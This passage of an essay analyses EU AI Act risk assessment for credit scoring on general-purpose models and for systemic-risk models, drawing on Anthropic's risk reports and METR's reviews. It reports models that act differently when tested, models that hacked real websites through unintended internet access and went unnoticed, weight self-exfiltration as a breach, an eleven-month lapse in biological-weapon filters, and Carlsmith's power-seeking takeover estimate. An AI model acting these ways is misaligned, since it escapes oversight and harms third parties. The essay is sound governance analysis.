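*What the model's maker must disclose.* Article 53 requires the maker to give companies that build on its model the documentation they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations. The documentation must describe, among other things, the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data. The maker can withhold trade secrets. Makers of free and open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model poses a systemic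 risk.

The bank can also obtain information through Article 25(4). As the provider of a high-risk system, it must have a written agreement with its component suppliers that sets out the information and technical access it needs to comply with the Act.

The documentation may list public websites and licensed texts as sources of training data, but it need not include error rates for credit scoring. The bank can measure some of these itself, for example by changing only the surname on an application. It cannot tell whether its test cases were in the model's training data, in which case good results would prove little. It also does not know how many other lenders use the same model and may repeat its errors.

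This gap also affects the applicant. Under Article 86, someone refused a loan based on a high-risk system's output can ask the bank to explain the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it. The bank can describe its instructions and the data it supplied, but it may not be able to determine why the model gave a low rating. A language model can produce a plausible explanation on request, but that explanation may not match how it arrived at the rating.

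*Which authority supervises.* The European Parliament and Council changed the division of work in the new Article 75(1). The AI Office supervises AI systems that are, or are built into, very large online platforms or search engines, whoever developed the model. It is responsible for other systems only if the provider, or another company in the same group, developed the model inside them, and there are exceptions for financial institutions and others. If the chatbot is not part of such a platform or search engine, its maker may therefore answer to a different authority from the bank:

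| Arrangement | Provider of the scoring system | Authority that supervises the provider |
|---|---|---|
| The bank builds on another company's model | The bank | National financial supervisor |
| The bank's own group developed the model | The bank | National financial supervisor |
| The bank uses a ready-made chatbot sold for every purpose, whose maker also developed the model | The chatbot's maker | AI Office |
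| The bank uses a ready-made chatbot sold for every purpose, whose maker licensed the model | The chatbot's maker | National market surveillance authority |

Under Article 74(6), the financial supervisor oversees high-risk systems directly connected with financial services, unless the member state has chosen another authority. In all four arrangements, a national authority supervises the bank as a deployer, and the Commission supervises the model.

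A financial supervisor that finds that applicants with foreign surnames get lower scores may need information about the model that the bank does not have. Under Article 75(3), the supervisor can ask the AI Office, which must respond within 30 days with the information it considers relevant. The European Commission can also evaluate the model and request access to it, including its source code. According to the online edition *EU AI Act*, a separate rule covers general-purpose systems that deployers can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose. If a national authority has sufficient reason to consider such a system non-compliant, it must work with the AI Office to evaluate it.

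These powers could close much of the information gap, but only after an authority has become suspicious, and the bank has to judge its residual risk before it starts scoring applicants.

### An unknown mix of uses

The maker of a general chatbot faces a further problem, because the overall risk depends on what people use the chatbot for. Suppose it answers 10 million requests a month and makes a severe error in 1 of 1,000 credit assessments, but in only 1 of a million other answers. The expected number of severe errors would range from 10 a month if no requests were for credit assessments to 10,000 if all of them were.

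| Share of credit assessments | Severe errors in credit assessments | Other severe errors | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 2% | 200 | 10 | 210 |

The risk differs tenfold even though the chatbot is the same. The average error rate is tiny in both cases (0.0002% and 0.0021%), so a provider that reported only the average could make a serious problem for borrowers look negligible.

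The maker may not know how much its model is used for each purpose. If a bank runs the model on its own servers, the maker sees none of the requests. Even when the maker can read the requests, it may not be able to tell what they are for. A request to summarise someone's finances could come from a lender, a tax adviser or the person concerned.

The mix of tasks in a published test may be quite different from the bank's. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for most people. Of these questions, 58% included an image, and visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The same models would probably have scored higher on a test with fewer images. A bank whose applicants send photographs of handwritten payslips should therefore not rely on a model's average score.

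### Wording and inconsistent answers

Kelly and colleagues at Google tested how reliably models answer simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into 136 families, each with an original question and three equally difficult variants that changed the names, the order of clauses or the picture. Each model answered every question six times.

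On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would get a whole family right if it answered each of the four questions four times. The five models' average fell to 85.8%, with individual results from 80.5% to 92.4%.

The calculation explains the drop. If a model gives c correct answers in six attempts, the chance that four of them, drawn at random, are all correct is

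C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c.

| Correct answers out of six | Accuracy on a single try | Chance that four answers are all correct |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 0% |

The result for a family is the product of the results for its four questions. A model that always answers three of them correctly and makes one mistake in six on the fourth has a single-try accuracy of 96%, but only a 33% chance of getting the whole family right.

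The errors clustered in certain questions. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would give 16 correct answers in a row in only about 61% of families (0.97^16 ≈ 0.61). The actual figure was about 86%. A provider can therefore look for the kinds of cases that cause trouble, but asking again may not help a borrower who has such a case.

Kelly and colleagues deliberately made the test unfavourable to models by keeping only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the 86% does not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. Individual human testers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, a smaller share than the best models did on a single try. Each person answered a given question only once, so the study also cannot show whether people are more consistent than models.

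The method would still suit the bank. It could take 500 real applications, write four versions of each with the same facts in different words, and score every version four times, for a total of 8,000 scores. If the label changed for 40 of the 500 applicants, access to credit would depend partly on wording or chance for 8% of them. The bank could reduce the randomness in the model's settings, but different wording could still change the result. It could also score each application several times and have an employee decide when the scores disagree.

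Consistent scores can still be wrong. A model that rates every part-time worker as risky would pass this test, so the bank also has to compare the scores with actual repayments. Models also often detect when they are being tested and may behave differently, so good test results are weaker evidence of how they behave in everyday use.

### Updates to the model

A test applies to one version of a model, and versions change quickly. Kelly and colleagues finished writing their questions in late July 2026 and published their results about four months later. Of the 18 models in their study, 16 came out during that period. They had used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to select questions but could not include it in the final comparison, because Google had retired it and redirected requests to its successor, Gemini 3.6 Flash.

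If that happened to the bank, a different model could score its applicants without any visible change in the software. The update could be harmful even if the overall rate of severe errors stayed the same. Suppose the old and new versions each make 30 severe errors in 3,000 test applications. If only 15 of these errors are the same, the new version has corrected 15 and introduced 15 others, all of which could affect self-employed people.

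The bank should therefore run the same applications through both versions and examine every changed score. It needs notice of the update and a period when both versions are available to do this. If the maker provides neither, the bank may learn of the update only when its refusal rate changes.

### Agents that act through tools

An agent is an AI system that uses other software to carry out a task in several steps. A loan agent might read an application, retrieve account statements, query a credit register, calculate the applicant's disposable income, score the application and send the letter. A mistake in the second step can spoil every step after it. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the errors are independent, all six succeed 94% of the time. In a task with 20 steps, all of them succeed 82% of the time.

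Real agents can do better because they sometimes notice and correct their own mistakes, or worse because one misread document may affect every later step. Kelly and colleagues excluded tools so that their results would reflect the model alone. The bank therefore cannot use such results to estimate how its agent will perform, and must test the agent with the register and the other software it will use.

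The number of possible paths also makes assessment difficult. An agent that can choose among five tools at each of six steps has 15,625 possible sequences (5^6). Most are pointless, but the bank cannot assume that the agent will never take them. Limiting the worst consequences is easier than testing every path. For instance, the bank could require an employee to approve each refusal before the agent sends it. This would not change the classification, but it would give the employee a chance to stop a mistaken refusal.

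The European Commission's draft also applies its rule on combined systems to agents, so a component that only retrieves account statements can lose its exemption when it works with other components to score borrowers. BSA objects that this treats the developer of a component as the developer of the whole system. The draft classifies the combination without naming its provider, so it does not assign that role to the component's developer. The final version should make clear that the provider is whoever combines the components for that purpose.

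### Possible remedies

*Restricting uses.* The maker of a chatbot can rule out credit scoring in its documentation, which may change who is responsible but does not stop anyone from using the chatbot that way. A technical filter can block such requests, but it also blocks some harmless ones. Suppose 10,000 of the 10 million monthly requests are credit assessments, and a filter catches 95% of them but blocks 1% of all other requests. It would miss 500 credit assessments and block almost 100,000 harmless requests. Such a filter makes more sense for harms serious enough to justify many false alarms.

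The Omnibus takes this approach to AI-generated sexual images. The new prohibition also covers a system that its provider never intended for such images, if they are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. The European Parliament and Council mention refusal training, filters and abuse detection, and expect providers to correct misuse they observe. EU law can therefore require safeguards against a dangerous use whether or not the provider intended that use. This approach would be harder to apply to credit scoring, which is legal and useful when a bank does it well.

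*Assessment by scenario.* The provider could assess a limited number of concrete situations, starting with the most severe possible harms, instead of estimating one risk for the whole chatbot. For the bank, these might include a self-employed applicant with an irregular income, a refugee without a credit history and a payslip that is hard to read. This fits the Act well because each scenario has a purpose, a group of affected people and a testable harm.

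A provider can undermine a scenario-based assessment by choosing scenarios its system handles well or by training the model on them. To reduce this problem, Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544 questions. A standards organisation or the AI Office could do the same with scenarios for credit scoring, but the scenarios would still miss uses that nobody has thought of.

Makers could tell authorities and customers roughly how many requests fall into each category, and banks could tell the maker how many people they score and which errors they find. Article 53 requires the maker to give the bank information, but when the bank is the provider, it has no equivalent duty to the maker.

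Pooling the results would be particularly useful for rare errors. Suppose 20 banks each check 1,000 decisions and find no severe error. One bank can only put the upper bound on the rate of severe errors at 0.3%, while together they can put it at 0.015%. This works only if the banks use the same version of the system in much the same way. They would also have to share totals instead of customers' records, and competitors may be reluctant to reveal their errors to each other.

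As the deployer, the bank knows its applicants, its lending rules and the consequences of a wrong refusal, so it can assess credit scoring far better than a maker that has to consider 25 kinds of high-risk use at once. In this respect, BSA is right that responsibility should lie with the company that chooses the use. However, many deployers have no one who could design the necessary tests, and a bank cannot assess the chatbot if its managers do not know that loan officers are using it.

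Ideally, the bank would assess credit scoring and the maker would supply what the bank cannot find out, including known weaknesses by type of task and advance notice of changes. A large bank can insist on this in the written agreement under Article 25(4), but a small one may have to accept the maker's standard contract. The same article allows the AI Office to recommend voluntary model terms for these agreements. Such terms could let a customer keep the old version of an AI model until the customer has repeated its tests on the new one.

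## Assessing systemic risk in the most capable models

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risk separately, whatever their customers use the models for. Developers are better placed to do this than their customers. A bank can test how a chatbot scores borrowers, but it has neither the means nor much reason to find out whether the underlying model could help a terrorist build a biological weapon. The developers' duty has applied since 2 August 2025, well before the high-risk rules.

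### Which models the duty covers

Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of their actual or foreseeable effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The effects must be able to spread at scale to the products and companies that depend on the models.

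The words "specific to" could exclude some widespread harms. If a model marks down women's CVs, every recruitment tool built on it may repeat the error. But much weaker models can have the same bias, so a developer could argue that the bias is not a systemic risk in the legal sense.

Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations such as additions and multiplications). Ten thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 29 days to perform that many. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting this condition, but may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

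Like the list in Annex III, the threshold is easy to check but does not measure risk. Better training methods can produce the same capabilities with less computation, and a small model trained on biological data could be more dangerous in one respect than a much larger chatbot.

Article 55 gives the providers of these models four further duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously;
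- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including those that arise during development;
- document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office; and
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

### The Code of Practice and its signatories

Article 55 does not explain how to estimate a systemic risk or when to accept one. Independent experts appointed by the Commission explained both in the Safety and Security chapter of a voluntary code, published in July 2025 (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). Following the Code is an accepted way to demonstrate compliance but not conclusive evidence of it. European Parliament Research points out that only harmonised standards create a presumption of conformity, and that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

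The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Companies that have not signed must still comply with Article 55 if their models are covered, but they must show compliance in another way.

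On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The European Commission's October report, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), interprets the part of the Code on who within a company is responsible for systemic risk, and includes a checklist. Under the Code, a company can meet this part by, among other things, giving the job of monitoring risk to a senior manager who does not also run research or product development.

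### The assessment step by step

Signatories first write a framework that describes how they will assess risks and decide whether to accept them. At a minimum, they must carry out a full assessment before placing a model on the market.

*Identification.* The developer compiles its own list of possible systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. Whatever it finds, it must also assess four risks that the Code specifies:

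| Specified risk | What the developer must consider |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Whether the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more harmful |
| Loss of control | Whether people could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model |
| Cyber offence | Whether the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks |
| Harmful manipulation | Whether the model can distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers |

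Discrimination is not among the four. The developer must consider it when compiling its own list, but may conclude that it is not systemic.

*Evaluation.* The developer then gathers general information, such as past incidents and forecasts, and tests the model. One method is an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. Suppose 100 people without biological training take a harmless test of laboratory planning, half of them with the model. If 20 of the 50 with the model pass and 10 of the 50 without it pass, the estimated uplift is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 38.

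The developer also has to model the risk by describing how a capability could lead to harm, because an uplift of 20 points is not the probability of an attack. For example, someone who wants to cause an epidemic would have to gain access to the model, get past its filters, obtain materials and carry out the work without being caught, and each step may be a chance to stop them.

*Estimation.* Samwald and colleagues require an estimate of both probability and severity, the two elements of risk in Article 3(2), but leave the format open. The estimate can be a single word such as "moderate", a matrix entry such as "unlikely" with "high" impact, or a percentage range for probability with a range of damage in euros. Matrices have the weaknesses that Cox found.

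To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the developer must define measurable tiers of model capability for each of the four specified risks, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also include a safety margin to allow for uncertain test results, later improvements to the model and safeguards that might fail. Suppose the next tier in the biological example starts at an uplift of 30 points. The measured uplift of 20 points is below that threshold, but the interval extends above it. A cautious developer would either test more people or apply the safeguards for the higher tier now.

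If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must not proceed until it has taken further measures and repeated the assessment. It explains its decision in a Model Report, which it normally gives to the AI Office by the release date. The only redactions allowed are those that national security laws require. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the Office can check what a score means.

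After release, signatories monitor the model by collecting information about its capabilities and effects. They must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless it is at least as safe as one that has already passed. Signatories normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. They generally have to update the Model Report for their most capable models at least every six months.

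The Code's deadlines for incident reports largely match those in Article 73, but it adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. These include a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) out of secure storage.

### Comparison with the high-risk assessment

| | High-risk system | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider assesses | A system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse | A model's capabilities and tendencies, whatever its purpose |
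| How it expresses probability | Tests against "probabilistic thresholds"; no prescribed format for the risk estimate | Numbers or words |
| Who sets the acceptable level | The provider | The provider, in its framework |

The provider of a CV-screening tool therefore has to test it against numerical thresholds, while the developer of a highly capable model may describe the risk of a pandemic as "moderate". This difference is understandable, because the CV provider can count errors in 3,000 applications and nobody has comparable data on pandemics caused by AI. But it means that outsiders have the least precise estimates for the most severe harms.

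The AI Office receives the developer's reasoning automatically, whereas the authorities that supervise most high-risk systems have to ask for it. The public may see only a summary, and only where publishing it is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but that setting the criteria in advance keeps them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. This protection is limited because the Code also lets signatories update their frameworks, as long as they record what they changed and why. A developer whose model is about to reach a tier could change the tier's criteria, although it would have to justify this to the AI Office.

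### "Low" and "very unlikely" in Anthropic's risk reports

The US developer Anthropic publishes risk reports under its own safety policy. These describe in unusual public detail how a laboratory judges such risks, though they are not the Model Reports that the Code requires. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the period up to 15 July. It also covers Model 2, an internal model that the company does not plan to release. It is uncertain how far the AI Act applies to a model that its developer uses only internally.

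Anthropic states its main conclusions in words. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (roughly, a model acting against its developers' intentions) as "low", up from "very low" in February. It bases this rating on a series of claims, for example that severe misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed, and that the resulting harm is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

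There is a formula behind these words. As the blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains, Anthropic divides the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment across many situations and unknown misalignment in particular situations. For each part it considers three factors:

Risk = probability of occurrence × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that remains unmitigated

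The result depends heavily on how one reads the words. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" to mean that safeguards prevent 80% of the harm. Multiplying 0.01 by the remaining 0.2 gives a risk of 0.002. A second reader who accepts the same argument but assumes 10% and 55% gets 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045, which is more than twenty times as high.

Anthropic also changed some of its thresholds between the two reports. According to Mowshowitz, the new threshold for novel biological weapons considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts. He finds this a reasonable main scenario but worries that it leaves out other routes. He also expects that a laboratory whose model crossed a threshold in a seemingly harmless way would change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it.

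Tests can also become less useful as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated AI research have become saturated, meaning that models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. Anthropic still rates the risk from automated AI research as low, but with less confidence. A tier defined by such a test could still be measured, but it would no longer give a warning.

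### Eleven months without biological filters

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that block requests for help with biological weapons. The most concrete disclosure in the August report is that from May 2025 to April 2026 these classifiers did not run on the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback, as *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could find suspicious exchanges without going back to the transcripts.

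Anthropic later used one of its models to search all the human messages from this period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. This is somewhat reassuring, but the count leaves out any high-risk transcripts the model missed.

Anthropic raised its February assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after learning that some people had used its models without the filters. It had not learned anything new about what the models could do. Suppose a filter stops 99% of the dangerous requests it checks. If it checks all of them, 1% get through. If a tenth bypass it, 0.9 × 1% + 10% = 10.9% get through, almost eleven times as many. The Code's safety margin is meant to allow for safeguards that someone deactivates, but a developer cannot easily choose the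 right margin if it does not know about a gap in its safeguards.

Mowshowitz similarly questions Anthropic's claim that its monitoring would reveal serious misalignment. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed old records after problems at OpenAI.

### What outside reviewers could check

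METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed parts of both reports. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the report's evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed only because of later evidence, including its own tests. The report's evidence included a survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

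Three METR researchers reviewed the August section on misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

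For the section on automated research, METR had much more access. The fear is that AI could speed up AI development so much that people would not have time to notice and correct dangerous behaviour. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

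The public and private versions of the August report differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

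Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was accurate as a central estimate, but it left out the uncertainty a reader would need to judge how close the company was. If a signatory of the Code had set a tier at a factor of two, its safety margin should have required it to act before reaching 1.97.

Outsiders cannot repeat most of METR's analysis. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. That reason is legitimate, since publishing the evidence could itself increase the risk, but the public then has to rely on METR's judgement as well as Anthropic's. The AI Office's right to unredacted Model Reports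 is therefore valuable, if the Office has staff who can evaluate them.

### The dispute over numbers for rare catastrophes

Some researchers try to describe risk with probabilities instead of words by dividing a catastrophe into steps and estimating how likely each one is. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this for loss of control over AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and the estimates cover the period up to 2070.

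| Step | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Developers can feasibly build capable AI systems that plan and act strategically | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in harmful, high-impact ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

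Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the estimate to more than 10%.

This method lets a critic dispute a particular step instead of the word "low". The estimate can also change with events. Someone who now considers the first step certain would get about 8% without changing anything else.

But small disagreements about each probability can change the result a lot. If the first five probabilities are each ten percentage points lower, the result is 1.8%, and if they are each ten points higher, it is 12%. Nobody has data that could settle differences of this size. Splitting a catastrophe into many steps can also make it look improbable, as with risk hacking, and the assessor may overlook other ways it could happen.

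Mowshowitz similarly objects that Anthropic's formula is true by definition but useful only if someone can measure its terms. METR's criticism of the February survey shows that measurement is hard even for questions about the present, because people struggle to give well-calibrated answers about how much a model helps them. An estimate such as 0.3% could make such guesses seem more reliable than they are.

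Providers can correct these estimates only very slowly from experience. If the true probability of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of ten years without one is about 99%. If it is 1 in 100, the chance is still about 90%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be little help in judging which estimate was right, whereas the provider of a CV tool can correct its estimate after a single audit.

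The sceptics are right that a single overall probability is a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model. But that is no reason to use only words, because a word like "low" hides the same uncertainty and is harder to dispute. Developers can measure many individual steps, such as how much traffic a filter covers, how many planted attacks the monitoring detects and how much a model helps novices. They could give numbers for these and wide ranges for the rest.

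Developers could also define the terms they use to describe risk. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of up to 10% and "unlikely" for up to 33%. The Code does not require such definitions, but the AI Office could ask for them when it reviews a Model Report. It could then at least tell whether two developers that both call a risk "low" mean the same thing.
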